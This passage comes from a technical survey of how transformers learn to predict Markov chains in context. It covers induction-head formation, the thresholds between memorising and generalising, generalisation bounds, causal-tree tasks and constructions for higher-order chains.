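This argument applies only to circuits that average the prompt uniformly. It does not prove that every memorising transformer needs an MLP block before its second attention layer, because attention can also combine two states nonlinearly by matching them. An attention-only induction head obtains pair counts this way.

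### The first threshold is partly a race

All the models first learned to predict from state frequencies. With fewer than about 94 training chains, they then moved to unigram memorising and gradually to bigram memorising. With more chains, they switched abruptly to bigram generalising. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 models with different seeds on 94 chains, and each one either formed an induction head fairly early or still had none after 50,000 training steps.

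They explain this as a race between two circuits, an induction head and one that memorises the chains. The time an induction head takes to form hardly depends on the number of chains, while memorising takes longer the more chains there are. Once one circuit predicts well, it leaves less error for the other to correct, so the other gets a smaller gradient. A small early lead can therefore decide which circuit forms, even if the other would eventually have reached a lower loss.

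Gibson and colleagues tested this by reducing the gradient for attention to the previous state to a tenth of its size, without changing what the model computes. The induction head formed more slowly, and the threshold roughly doubled. In another experiment, they gave the second MLP block the true identity of the chain, which raised the threshold about tenfold. The first experiment is better evidence for a race because it changes only the speed of learning. The second also removes the need to infer the chain's identity, which lowers the loss that memorising can eventually reach.

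A race between the two circuits may not fully explain the switch to generalising. Their calculations also show that the loss of the ideal unigram memorising predictor rises with the number of chains and eventually exceeds that of bigram generalising. This would favour the switch even if both circuits formed equally fast.

### The second threshold is a limit on storage

Above the first threshold, the induction head forms first, but memorising can still reach a lower training loss, so with enough further training the model shifts to memorising and gets worse on new chains. The training loss keeps falling, so only a test on new chains can reveal the change. Training on fresh sequences from the same chains does not prevent this, because the model overfits to the list of chains rather than to particular sequences.

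Generalisation lasts longer when there are more chains. Gibson and colleagues measured the time from when the induction head formed until the training loss fell below that of the ideal bigram generalising predictor. A curve fitted to these times goes to infinity at about 7,000 chains, which is their estimate of the second threshold. They also measured the share of chains on which a model did better than the generalising predictor. This share started to fall at about 256 chains, and a straight line fitted to the data reaches zero at about 5,000. Both estimates are extrapolations, but they agree reasonably well.

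Above the second threshold, the model apparently cannot store enough about the chains for memorising to be useful. Experiments on a simplified version of the memorising circuit suggest which components set this limit. Adding a hidden layer to the MLP block that encodes pairs hardly changed the number of chains at which memorising stopped being useful, but removing one of the two hidden layers from the block that looks up probabilities reduced this number about tenfold. Lengthening the task vector raised it steeply. The original model's second MLP block has about 33,000 weights, which would be enough for about 360 chains at one weight per free probability. This is at least the right order of magnitude for the point where memorising becomes incomplete.

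The memorising circuit can also learn to generalise. If the task vector has at least about 100 entries, one for each possible pair of states, it can carry the transition frequencies of any chain. When trained on enough chains, the simplified circuit came close to the bigram generalising predictor, even though the circuit had no induction head. Uniform attention in the second layer therefore does not prove that a model is memorising.

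By contrast, in the regression theory of Lu and colleagues, further training does not turn a generalising layer back into a memorising one, because a single linear layer cannot store a list of tasks.

### How long the induction head takes to form

To explain the timing of the jump to bigram generalising, Gibson and colleagues reduced the transformer to a model that they could analyse by hand. They assumed unlimited chains, removed the MLP blocks and used the symmetry between states to eliminate most weights. Two attention parameters then do nearly all the work. The first, $\delta$, is the extra score that the first layer gives to the previous position, and the second, $\beta$, is the score that the second layer gives to a match. When both are zero, the model predicts from state frequencies. If training scores only the prediction after the last of $N$ tokens, the parameters initially grow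 at the rates

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt}\approx\frac{I}{3N}\Big(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1N\Big),\qquad \frac{d\delta}{dt}\approx\frac{F}{3N},$$

where $I$ and $F$ are positive constants that depend on the distribution of chains. For ten states with uniformly drawn rows, $F$ is about 0.08.

The sum in the first equation, which is close to $\log N$, comes from a weak correlation. Before the first layer learns to copy, position $i$ holds the average of the first $i$ tokens. A state that often follows the current state tends to have the current state just before it, so the average at its position contains a small excess of the current state, of order $1/i$. Matching on this excess improves the prediction a little. The excesses add up over the prompt, and the second layer's uniform attention divides the total by $N$. In the item-label task of Muşat and colleagues, by contrast, only one position holds the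 answer, so there is no such sum and formation takes time of order $N^2$.

$\delta$ grows because a random chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to its state from two steps earlier. Since $\beta$ grows faster, it determines the formation time, which is proportional to $N/\log N$. If the loss includes the prediction at every position, as in language-model training, averaging over the prompt lengths gives $N/(\log N)^2$. Lengthening the context from 256 to 1,024 tokens should increase the formation time 3.2-fold under the first formula and 2.6-fold under the second. These heuristic derivations keep only the largest terms and do not prove convergence.

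One test of the theory replaced the second-to-last state of each sequence with a random draw, which removes the tendency to return. As predicted, $\beta$ still grew in proportion to time, while $\delta$ grew with the square of time instead of linearly.

The predicted dependence on context length also held in the reduced model and in a larger transformer with learned embeddings and an MLP readout. That transformer used plain stochastic gradient descent and learned a separate score for each distance between tokens. With AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size, the formation time hardly depended on context length when the training loss included every position. The prediction failed with rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. The model with the thresholds at 94 and 7,000 chains uses both AdamW and rotary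 encoding, so the scaling law does not describe it.

### Limited chains, new states and new priors

*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (Lepage, Mary and Picard, 2025) trained transformers on 1,000-token sequences from between 1 and 10,000 Markov chains, each with 30 states. The transition matrices were sparse, with Dirichlet parameters of 0.1 instead of one, so a few next states received most of the probability. Large models memorised the chains when there were few, and switched abruptly to estimating transition probabilities from the prompt when there were many. With many chains, models that represented each token with 32 or fewer numbers neither memorised nor estimated well. A model can learn to generalise even from a single chain if the names of its states keep changing during training.

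They then trained on one chain but randomly relabelled its states for every sequence. These models predicted new chains about as well as models trained on a new matrix for every sequence. Relabelling turns one matrix into up to $30!$ matrices, far too many to store. An ideal predictor for this training set would still use the fixed underlying matrix and infer only the labels, much as the best predictor in the experiments of Feder and Urbanke infers a hidden code. The two-layer models evidently learned the more general method of counting transitions instead.

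A method that works for new chains may still depend on the number of states. With ordinary learned embeddings, accuracy dropped on chains with fewer than 30 states, and the models could not handle more than 30 because they had no vectors for the extra states. Lepage and colleagues therefore gave every sequence a new set of random, mutually perpendicular state vectors. This required a larger, four-layer network, but its error stayed close to the counting rule's, even for chains with more than twice as many states as in training.

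Lepage and colleagues also changed the Dirichlet parameter at test time. Models with learned embeddings did very well near the training value of 0.1, but their error grew considerably as the parameter increased. With random vectors, the error was slightly higher near 0.1 but grew less. Part of this growth would occur even with a perfect learner. After 33 visits to a state, adding 0.1 to each count, which is optimal for the training chains, gives an unseen transition a probability of 0.003. Adding one, which is optimal when the parameter is one, gives 0.016. The counting rule used for comparison appears to use the new parameter, which gives it an advantage over any model trained only at 0.1.

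### Bounds for finite pretraining data

These experiments use a limited number of chains but draw unlimited sequences from each. Generalisation bounds for finite data require a definition of what counts as a sample, because the tokens in a sequence depend on one another.

*Transformers as Algorithms* (Li, Ildiz and colleagues, 2023) bounds the excess error by a term of order $1/\sqrt{nT}$ when training uses $T$ tasks with one sequence of $n$ examples each. The bound therefore depends on the total number of examples, and it holds both for i.i.d. examples and for trajectories of stable dynamical systems. Each example influences all later predictions in its sequence, so the $n$ losses are not independent even when the examples are. To handle this dependence, the proof requires stability, meaning that replacing one example in a prompt of length $m$ changes the expected loss by at most a constant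 divided by $m$.

They proved that a softmax transformer with $D$ layers and MLP blocks is stable if its weights and inputs are bounded. Replacing any example before the query changes the output by at most

$$\frac{2}{2m-1}\big((1+\Gamma)e^\Gamma\big)^D,$$

where $\Gamma$ limits how sharply attention can focus. Li and colleagues consider the exponential dependence on depth acceptable because typical transformers are not very deep. But for $\Gamma=1$ and 12 layers, the factor in brackets, raised to the power $D$, is already about 670 million, so the bound says nothing useful about prompts of ordinary length.

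The condition on $\Gamma$ also excludes the first layer of a precise induction head. For softmax attention to put most of its weight on one of $m$ positions, that position's score must exceed the others by at least about $\log m$, and Li and colleagues show that stability can fail when $\Gamma$ grows that fast. The induction head's prediction may still be stable, since replacing one token changes only a few counts, but that does not follow from this theorem.

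The $1/\sqrt{nT}$ bound concerns new sequences from the training tasks, so a model that has memorised its training chains can satisfy it and still fail on a new chain. Li and colleagues treat new tasks separately. In their experiments, the error on new tasks depended mainly on the number and complexity of the training tasks, so longer training sequences cannot make up for having too few tasks.

*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) instead bounds the error of a language model, pretrained mostly on text, when its prompt is a single Markov sequence whose tokens serve as the samples. The bound depends on the chain's mixing time, roughly the number of steps before its state barely depends on where it started. Each token provides less information when the chain mixes slowly, just as each regression example does when the examples are correlated. The bound also includes a term for the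 difference between the language model and a hypothetical one pretrained on Markov chains, so a long prompt alone does not guarantee a small error.

A third approach avoids the dependence between tokens by counting each whole sequence as one sample. Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré (2026), in *Universality and Generalization of Causal Transformers Across Context Lengths*, consider $N$ independent training sequences whose tokens may depend on each other in any way compatible with a smoothness condition. The root-mean-square error of the best-fitting transformer of a suitable size is at most of order

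$$\Big(\frac{\log\log N}{\log N}\Big)^{\beta/(d+2)},$$

where $d$ is the dimension of the tokens and $\beta$ now measures the smoothness of the rule to be learned. The context length does not appear, so the guarantee is the same for sequences of a hundred tokens and a million.

However, the rate is very slow. For one-dimensional tokens and $\beta=1$, increasing the number of sequences from a million to a trillion lowers this expression only from 0.57 to 0.49. The result also assumes that training finds weights close to the best fit, and adds a term for any shortfall.

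The smoothness condition excludes the Markov chains in this section. Furuya and colleagues treat a longer sequence as a finer sampling of the same continuous signal, so neighbouring tokens must become more alike as the sequence gets longer. A chain that jumps between ten states does not behave this way, and neither does text, where a longer sequence means more words. In their measurements, the largest jumps shrank at finer time scales for several physical signals, such as weather data, as expected, but hardly shrank for text embeddings.

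## Sequences generated on a fixed causal tree

In a first-order Markov chain, each token's parent is the token just before it. Nichani and colleagues asked whether gradient descent can also find parents in other positions. In their task, every prompt follows the same unknown pattern of parents but has a new transition matrix, so a model has to store the pattern in its weights and estimate the matrix from the prompt. They proved that a simplified softmax transformer trained by gradient descent learns to do both.

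### One graph, many transition matrices

The pattern is a directed graph on the positions 1 to $T$. Every arrow points from an earlier position to a later one, and each position has at most one parent, so the graph consists of one or more separate trees. A position without a parent is a root.

To generate a prompt, Nichani and colleagues draw a transition matrix $\pi$ over $S$ states and fill in the positions in order. A root gets its state from the stationary distribution $\mu$ of $\pi$. Any other position $i$ has a parent $p(i)$ and gets its state from the row of $\pi$ for the parent's state. The exception is the last token, which they draw uniformly and independently of the earlier tokens. The model has to output the distribution of the next token, which is the row $\pi(\cdot\mid s_T)$.

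If $p(i)=i-1$ for every position up to the last, the prompt is a Markov chain, and the task differs from the one Edelman and colleagues studied only in its random last token.

If instead every even position $2k$ has the parent $2k-1$ and the odd positions are roots, the prompt is a list of input-label pairs, as in the regression problem of Garg and colleagues. The hidden rule is a function $f$, with $\pi(f(s)\mid s)=1$. Inputs and labels come from the same $S$ symbols, and in this version of regression $f is a lookup table, so what a model learns about one input doesn't help with another. The theorems require every transition to have a positive probability, so they don't cover a deterministic function. They do cover noisy labels, such as a rule that gives the right label 90% of the time and a random other symbol otherwise.

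### The two-layer solution

The solution is an induction head whose first layer copies the token of each position's parent instead of its predecessor. The scores in this layer depend only on the two positions, and position $i$ has a large score for $p(i)$. The second layer then matches and averages as it does for Markov chains, so the output is

$$\hat\pi(s'\mid s_T)=\frac{\#\{i:\ s_{p(i)}=s_T,\ s_i=s'\}}{\#\{i:\ s_{p(i)}=s_T\}}.$$

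Suppose instead that in the prompt A B A A B A, position 1 is the parent of positions 2, 3 and 4, and position 2 is the parent of position 5.

| Position | Token | Parent | Copied token | Second-layer weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | none | 0 |
| 2 | B | 1 | A | 1/3 |
| 3 | A | 1 | A | 1/3 |
| 4 | A | 1 | A | 1/3 |
| 5 | B | 2 | B | 0 |
| 6 (query A) | A | none | average of all tokens | 0 |

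The estimate for B is 1/3. Treating the same six tokens as a Markov chain gave 2/3, so a model that used the wrong graph would get the wrong answer even if it counted correctly.

A root has no parent to copy, so its first-layer attention scores are all equal and it stores the average of the tokens up to its position. This average usually matches the query less well than an exact copy does, so a second layer with sharp attention gives it almost no weight. The table again leaves out position 1, which can only copy its own token.

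### Why the gradient favours the true parent

Nichani and colleagues trained a reduced model that has only the parts this solution needs. Let $a_{ij}$ be the first-layer attention from position $i$ to position $j$. The prediction is a weighted average of the prompt's tokens, in which position $i$ has the weight

$$w_i\propto\exp\Big(\beta\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,\mathbb 1[s_j=s_T]\Big).$$

At the start of training, $\beta$ is tiny and each token in the first layer attends evenly to the tokens before it. The $w_i$ are then all nearly equal, so the model predicts the token frequencies in the prompt, which are close to $\mu$.

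Now increase $a_{ij}$ a little. This raises the weight of position $i$ in prompts where the token at $j$ equals the query, and so raises the predicted probability of the token $s_i$. The effect on the log loss depends on the ratio $\pi(s_i\mid s_j)/\mu(s_i)$, which measures how much more often $s_i$ follows $s_j$ than it occurs overall. Since the weights sum to one, the other positions lose what position $i$ gains, which subtracts 1 on average. Up to a common factor and the effect of the first softmax, the push towards attending from $i$ to $j$ is therefore

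$$g_{ij}=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{s,s'}\frac{\pi(s'\mid s)}{\mu(s')}\,P(s_j=s,\,s_i=s')\Big]-1.$$

If $j$ is the parent of $i$, the probability in this formula is $\mu(s)\pi(s'\mid s)$, and the score becomes

$$g_{i,p(i)}=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{s,s'}\frac{\mu(s)\,\pi(s'\mid s)^2}{\mu(s')}\Big]-1.$$

This is the $\chi^2$ mutual information between the two tokens. It measures how far their joint distribution is from the product of their marginals, and it is zero only if the tokens are independent.

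The data processing inequality explains why no other earlier position can have a larger $g_{ij}$ than the parent. It states that if $W$ is related to $Z$ only through $Y$, then $W$ carries at most as much information about $Z$ as $Y$ does. In a tree, every other earlier position is related to $i$ only through the parent of $i$. For those positions, $g_{ij}$ combines the one-step rule with the joint distribution of two tokens further apart, so it isn't quite a mutual information. But Nichani and colleagues bound it by the average of the parent's $\chi^2$ information and position $j$'s, and the second is strictly smaller under their assumptions.

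For example, suppose a two-state chain stays in its current state with probability 0.9, so that $\mu$ is one half for each state. The ratio $\pi/\mu$ is 1.8 for two equal tokens and 0.2 for two different ones. A token equals its parent with probability 0.9, which gives a score of $0.9\times1.8+0.1\times0.2-1=0.64$. It equals its grandparent with probability 0.82, which gives a score of 0.512. The grandparent's own $\chi^2$ information is lower, at 0.41. The table adds a second chain, which stays in its current state with probability 0.1, and a prior that picks each chain half the time.

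| Candidate for attention | Stays with probability 0.9 | Stays with probability 0.1 | Equal mix of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Grandparent | 0.512 | −0.512 | 0 |
| Great-grandparent | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| The position itself | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |

Ancestors an even number of steps away cancel out in the mix, leaving those an odd number of steps away. This is the preference for odd distances that Edelman and colleagues found.

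The mix also shows that the gradient reflects more than correlations across the training set. When both chains are pooled, a token equals its parent exactly half the time, so the two are independent in the pooled data. The parent still scores 0.64 because each prompt's target comes from the same matrix as its other tokens. In prompts where tokens tend to repeat, the correct answer also tends to repeat the query.

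Since all the first-layer scores start equal, the parent's score becomes the highest at the first step. The gap then grows until the parent receives nearly all the attention. A root is independent of everything before it, so all its candidates score zero and its attention stays spread roughly evenly among them.

### What the theorems guarantee

The convergence theorem concerns training in two stages. Gradient descent first adjusts only the first layer, with the second fixed at a small multiple of the identity matrix, and then adjusts only the second. If the prompts are long enough, there are learning rates and numbers of steps for which the trained model satisfies

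$$L-L^*\lesssim\frac{\log T}{T_{\text{eff}}^{\,c\gamma}},\qquad a_{i,p(i)}\ge1-O\Big(\frac1T\Big)\ \text{ for every position } i \text{ with a parent}.$$

Here $L$ is the population loss and $L^*$ is the loss of a predictor that knows $\pi$. Every transition probability has to be at least $\gamma/S$, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. The number $\gamma$ also sets a minimum for how much the rows of $\pi$ differ from $\mu$, since a parent with no effect on its children would be impossible to find. The constant $c$ doesn't depend on $\gamma$ or $S$.

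The effective sequence length $T_{\text{eff}}$ is the prompt length divided by the largest number of leaves (positions without children) in any one tree. It is roughly the number of independent pieces of evidence in the prompt.

| Graph | Leaves in the largest tree | Effective length |
|---|---|---|
| Markov chain | 1 | $T$ |
| Input-label pairs | 1 | $T$ |
| Binary tree | about $T/2$ | about 2 |
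| One parent for all other positions | about $T$ | about 1 |

The last row reflects a real limitation of the data, because if all tokens have the same parent, they come from a single row of $\pi$ and the prompt contains no information about the other rows. For the binary tree, the definition is too pessimistic. The proof starts from a finer measure, $T^2/\sum_{i,j}\lambda^{d(i,j)}$, where $d(i,j)$ is the number of edges between two positions and $\lambda<1$ bounds how much of a correlation remains after each edge. On a binary tree this measure grows in proportion to $T$ when $\lambda$ is below about 0.71, so the theorem probably holds for many bushy trees that its statement excludes.

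The guaranteed rate is extremely slow. The proof gives $c=1/24$, and $\gamma=0.2$ for the two chains in the example, so the exponent is 1/120. Ignoring logarithms, doubling the prompt length lowers the bound by about 0.6%. The rate is this slow because the proof covers the second layer only until $\beta$ reaches about $\frac1{12}\log T_{\text{eff}}$. At an effective length of 1,000, a matching position then has less than twice the weight of a non-matching one, ignoring constants. The bound on the first layer is much stronger, so the theorem gives a stronger guarantee for finding the graph than for using it.

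The second theorem bounds the trained model's error on a prompt generated from a new transition matrix $\tilde\pi$, which doesn't have to resemble matrices drawn from the prior. If every entry of $\tilde\pi$ is at least $\gamma/S$, then with probability at least 0.99 over the prompt, every estimated next-state probability is within order $\log T/T_{\text{eff}}^{\,c\gamma}$ of the true value. The graph and the prompt length must stay the same as in training. The reduced model has a separate score for every pair of positions, so it cannot process a longer prompt, and on a different graph it would count the wrong pairs.

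This is weaker evidence than it seems that transformers generalise instead of memorising. The equal mix in the example satisfies all the conditions on the prior, so the theorems imply that the reduced model, trained on just two transition matrices, can predict every two-state chain whose transition probabilities are all at least 0.1, given long enough prompts. A full transformer trained on so few matrices would almost certainly memorise them, as the models of Park and colleagues did with short lists of chains. The reduced model can't do this, because its output is always a weighted average of the prompt's tokens and it has no way to identify a chain and look up its matrix.

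### Testing the assumptions

The proof assumes training on the population loss, which gives the exact average gradient over all possible prompts. Of the proof's assumptions, this one seems the easiest to remove. In an appendix, Nichani and colleagues sketch a version for finite data that needs on the order of $T_{\text{eff}}\log T$ prompts. For a Markov chain of 1,000 tokens, that is about 7,000 prompts, multiplied by a constant that grows with $S$ and $1/\gamma$. The sketch replaces the second stage with one large step on a fresh set of prompts. It also uses the true next-token probabilities as labels, whereas ordinary training uses one sampled token. Sampled labels would add noise but have the right average, so they would probably change only the constant.

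The theorem trains the model in two stages, completing the first layer before the second. Edelman and colleagues and Muşat and colleagues, however, both found that the second layer starts to match tokens before the first learns to copy. The theorem's order is possible only because the second layer starts as a small multiple $\beta$ of the identity and so already matches equal tokens slightly. If it started at zero, the first layer would receive no gradient. Because $\beta$ stays tiny throughout the first stage, the model learns the entire graph while its predictions still look like token frequencies and its loss hardly falls. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) also uses two-stage training to prove convergence for first-order chains, with an error bound of the same form.

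The evidence that staging isn't essential is experimental. Nichani and colleagues trained two-layer disentangled transformers on 20-token prompts with ten states, starting all the weights at zero and training them together. The models reached the same solution for a Markov chain, input-label pairs and a random tree.

**Reduced weights.** The same experiments test the reduction of the model. For ten states and 20 positions, the full disentangled transformer has 5,700 weights. The reduced one has 310, because it keeps only the position scores of the first layer and the token scores of the second, and fixes the output. When Nichani and colleagues trained all 5,700 weights, only the blocks that belong to the solution became large, and the large entries in the first-layer block matched the arrows in the graph. Muşat and colleagues found a similar pattern, with some noise from the random starting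 weights, when they trained an attention-only transformer with ordinary query, key and value matrices on their item-label task.

To check that the results did not depend on the choice of these graphs, Nichani and colleagues also trained on 20 random graphs, each with three states and 20 positions. Across graphs, the average first-layer attention to the true parent was 0.84, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The effective length is at most 20 in these experiments, so training works well at lengths where the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

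They also proved that disentangled transformers and ordinary attention-only transformers of the same depth can compute the same functions. Gradient descent may still behave differently on the two, because the result covers only what they can represent. They also trained a more standard transformer with an MLP block between the attention layers. Its average first-layer attention again approximately matched the graph. With a random graph, however, the roots attended to the first token instead of spreading their attention evenly, which the theory does not predict.

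The prior over transition matrices must be unchanged by any relabelling of the states, and its average matrix must have all entries equal to $1/S$. The symmetry keeps the second layer simple. The condition on the average is needed because a position can attend to itself, and the data processing inequality does not rule this out. In the last row of the table of scores, a position's own score is 0.8 for the chain that stays put with probability 0.9, which is higher than the parent's 0.64. The position's own score falls to zero only after averaging over repeating and alternating chains.

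The result can therefore fail without this condition. Suppose the probability of staying in the same state is uniform between 0.5 and 1, so that every training chain tends to repeat itself. The average score is then 0.5 for the position itself and 0.33 for the parent. In the first stage of training, each position would learn to attend to itself in the first layer, and the model would end up predicting that the last token repeats. Preventing positions from attending to themselves in the first layer would avoid this failure, but the theorem as stated does not cover a model with that restriction.

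The lower bound on the transition probabilities seems to matter less in practice. No Dirichlet prior guarantees it for every matrix. With moderate parameters, though, 99% of the matrices drawn satisfy it with a reasonable $\gamma$, and one could discard the rest without losing the symmetry. In the ten-state experiments, the models still found the graph even though all Dirichlet parameters were 0.1, which puts about half of all transition probabilities below 0.001.

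Drawing the last token, which serves as the query, uniformly at random makes it independent of the rest of the prompt and gives every state equal weight in the loss. If the query came from the chain itself, common states would get more weight, so the parent's score would no longer be exactly a mutual information and the argument from the data processing inequality would have to be modified. This problem doesn't arise when the stationary distribution is uniform, as in the example, because the states then have equal weight either way.

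The task also has only one prediction per prompt, whereas language models learn from a prediction at every position. Edelman and colleagues trained on natural continuations at every position and still obtained induction heads, so the mechanism doesn't depend on the random query, at least for Markov chains.

When positions have several parents, Nichani and colleagues give only a construction and experiments, though a later proof covers training with several heads and a feed-forward layer. The argument about the largest score doesn't extend directly to this case. In *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained two attention heads to put their weight on positions with high mutual information, in a graph where most positions have two parents. Both heads settled on the same parent because they were maximising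 the same scores. Cheng, Huang and colleagues then gave each head its own scores, based on the transition probabilities from one particular parent, and proved that each head finds its parent. But this training maximises scores estimated in advance instead of predicting tokens, so the proof doesn't show that next-token training would lead the heads to different parents.

The graph also has to be the same in every prompt, while the grammatical links in a text change from sentence to sentence. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structures In-Context* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reverses this setup by fixing the transition matrix and changing the tree with each prompt.

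### Why the graph does not give the effects of interventions

Nichani and colleagues compare the first stage to Chow and Liu's 1968 method for learning trees from data. That method calculates the mutual information between every pair of variables and finds the tree whose edges have the largest total. The resulting tree has no arrows. If $X$ and $Y$ are dependent, drawing $X$ first and then $Y$ given $X$ gives the same joint distribution as drawing $Y$ first and then $X$ given $Y$, so passive observation alone cannot distinguish the two orders.

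The arrows in the transformer's graph get their direction only from the order of the tokens. In a log that lists each day's barometer reading before that day's weather, the arrow would run from the reading to the weather. Listing the weather first would reverse the arrow, even though nothing about the atmosphere had changed.

In the synthetic task, the arrows also have a causal meaning. The generator draws each token from its parent's row, so replacing a parent's state before drawing its children would change their distribution according to $\pi$. The random last token resembles a small experiment, since nothing earlier in the prompt influences it. The model predicts its successor correctly because the generator uses the same row of $\pi$ for a state whether that state was set at random or arose in the sequence.

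Observed sequences alone cannot confirm that one token affects another. Suppose a hidden cause determines both tokens of each pair and makes them agree 90% of the time, while neither token affects the other. If both states are equally common, the $\chi^2$ information between the tokens is still 0.64, and counting pairs still gives a predicted agreement of 90%. If someone set the first token by hand, the second would agree with it only half the time.

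## Higher-order Markov chains: what a transformer can represent

Each token in the trees of Nichani and colleagues has at most one parent. In a Markov chain of order $k$, the next token depends jointly on the previous $k$ tokens, which are its context. The hidden task is a table with one row of next-token probabilities for each possible context. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the table has $V^k$ rows.

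The counting method for first-order chains extends directly. The predictor finds every earlier position $i$ whose preceding $k$ tokens are the same as the last $k$ tokens of the prompt, and it averages over the tokens at those positions:

$$\hat p(m)=\frac{\#\{i:\ x_i=m,\ x_{i-j}=x_{T+1-j}\text{ for }j=1,\dots,k\}}{\#\{i:\ x_{i-j}=x_{T+1-j}\text{ for }j=1,\dots,k\}}.$$

If the rows are independent and uniformly random, adding one to each count again gives the Bayes-optimal predictor.

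Exact matches quickly become rare as the order grows. If all contexts are equally common, a prompt of $T$ tokens contains about $T/V^k$ exact matches. With five possible tokens, a prompt of 1,000 contains about 200 matches for a first-order chain, 40 for order two, 1.6 for order four and 0.06 for order six. Without a match the formula is undefined, and with one or two it gives zero probability to every token that did not follow them. Most of the theory concerns how small a transformer can be and still count exact matches, but for short prompts a transformer should not count only exact matches.

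### One head per earlier token

Nichani and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer for graphs in which each position has $k$ parents. A Markov chain of order $k$ is the special case in which the parents are the previous $k$ tokens. The first layer has $k$ attention heads, and head $j$ copies the $j$-th parent of every position. The second layer compares the copied tokens with the parents of the token it has to predict. Each agreement adds the same amount $\beta$ to the attention score, so an exact match scores $k\beta$ and anything else scores at most $(k-1)\beta$. As $\beta$ grows, all the attention goes to exact matches. Nichani and colleagues also trained transformers on graphs with two or three parents per position, and each head learned to copy one of the parents.

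This circuit needs more heads and longer vectors as the order grows, because every position has to store $k$ copied tokens separately. But in *Transformers on Markov Data*, Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) found that with one head per layer, two layers learned chains of order four, and three layers learned order eight, the highest they tried. Edelman and colleagues had earlier reported that single-head models did no better than a bigram predictor on higher-order chains, which suggested that the extra heads were necessary, but they trained for less time.

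### Doubling the window

Rajaraman and colleagues first show that extra layers can replace extra heads, even without MLP blocks or normalisation. In the first layer, each position combines its own token with the one before it. In the second, it combines its new vector with the vector two places back, so the result covers four tokens. The third layer extends this to eight. Each layer stores the new sum next to the old vector, so a later layer can recover the separate tokens by subtraction. A final layer compares contexts as in the $k$-head version.

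The depth therefore grows only as $\log_2 k$. The paper's count of $\lceil\log_2(k+1)\rceil$ layers appears to be one too low, because gathering the tokens alone takes that many. For $k=1$ the formula gives one layer, and for $k=6$ it gives three, which contradicts the paper's own lower bound. Adding one layer resolves both conflicts.

That lower bound covers attention-only transformers in which the attention of every layer except the last depends on positions alone. If layer $\ell$ has $H_\ell$ heads and there are $L$ layers, the last layer cannot single out exact matches of length $k$ whenever

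$$\prod_{\ell=1}^{L-1}(H_\ell+1)\le k-2.$$

Roughly, each head before the last layer computes a fixed weighted average of earlier tokens, and composing heads gives at most this many different averages at each position. If there are too few averages, a dot product between them cannot check all $k$ tokens. For two layers, the bound requires at least $k-2$ heads in the first layer, close to the $k$ that the construction uses.

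The assumption about positions matches the attention Rajaraman and colleagues saw in models trained on first-order chains, but at higher orders the attention varied more with the input. The theorem also leaves open whether an attention-only model could estimate the probabilities without an exact-match head, but it rules out such a head for two single-head layers at order four and three at order eight. Their trained models had learned both cases. Those models also had MLP blocks and normalisation, which were therefore natural candidates for an explanation.

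### Writing the context as one vector

A single head can store the whole context in one vector by weighting each of the $k$ tokens by a different power of two or three, because the weighted sum then determines every token and its position. Softmax attention can produce such weights from position scores alone.

The difficult part is comparing two of these codes. For $k=2$, give the older token weight 3 and the more recent one weight 1, and write the total weights on A and B as a pair. If the current context is A followed by B, its code is (3, 1).

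| Earlier context | Code | Dot product with (3, 1) | Dot product after dividing by lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B (exact match) | (3, 1) | 10 | 1.00 |
| A A | (4, 0) | 12 | 0.95 |
| B A | (1, 3) | 6 | 0.60 |
| B B | (0, 4) | 4 | 0.32 |

Plain attention would score A A above the exact match because the code for A A is a longer vector. Once all codes are rescaled to length one, the exact match scores highest. Layer normalisation can do this rescaling. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so if the model stores each vector together with its negative, the mean is zero and only the division by length remains.

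The model needs two codes at each position. The code $v_n$ covers the $k$ tokens before position $n$ and is the key. The code $u_n$ covers the $k$ tokens ending at position $n$ and is the query. Rajaraman and colleagues construct a transformer in which the first two layers compute one code each and the third compares them, so three layers with one head each are enough for any order.

*What One Cannot, Two Can* removes a layer. Two heads in the first layer can compute both codes at once. A single head is also enough, because an MLP block can work out one code from the other. If $V_n$ and $U_n$ are the weighted sums before rescaling and $e_x$ is the vector with a one for token $x$, then

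$$U_n=V_n+e_{x_n}-3^k e_{x_{n-k}}.$$

The MLP has to add the current token, which the residual connection supplies, and identify and subtract the oldest one. Suppose that $k=2$, the two tokens before the current one are A and then B, and the current token is A. Then $V_n=(9,3)$. The oldest token always has more than two thirds of the total weight, so subtracting half the total from each entry and setting negative results to zero leaves only A's entry positive. The update gives $(9,3)+(1,0)-(9,0)=(1,3)$, which is the correct code for B followed by A. With powers of two, the oldest token's share could be barely more than half, so this step would have a much smaller margin for error.

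The table compares the constructions. Precision is the number of bits per parameter, up to a constant factor, needed for an error of order $1/T$.

| Construction | Layers | Heads per layer | MLP and normalisation | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nichani and colleagues | 2 | $k$, then 1 | Neither | $\log T$ |
| Rajaraman and colleagues, attention only | About $\log_2k$ | 1 | Neither | $\log T$ |
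| Rajaraman and colleagues, constant depth | 3 | 1 | Normalisation makes the codes comparable | $\log T+k$ |
| *What One Cannot, Two Can* | 2 | 1 | MLP also derives one code from the other | $\log T+k$ |

The single-head constructions use fewer heads but need more numerical precision. For order eight with powers of three, a context of eight As and a context of seven As followed by a B have a similarity of about $1-5\times10^{-8}$, which is barely distinguishable from 1 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Any construction that packs the context into a vector of fixed size needs extra precision for the same reason, since the vector must have $V^k$ distinguishable values. The estimate of $\log T+k$ bits comes from a remark by Rajaraman and colleagues, whose proof does not track rounding errors.

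These results all concern what a transformer can represent, but there is some evidence that training finds something similar. In a two-layer, single-head model trained on chains of order three, the first layer's attention increased with distance from one to three places back and was close to zero beyond that, as in the two-layer construction.

### What one layer cannot do

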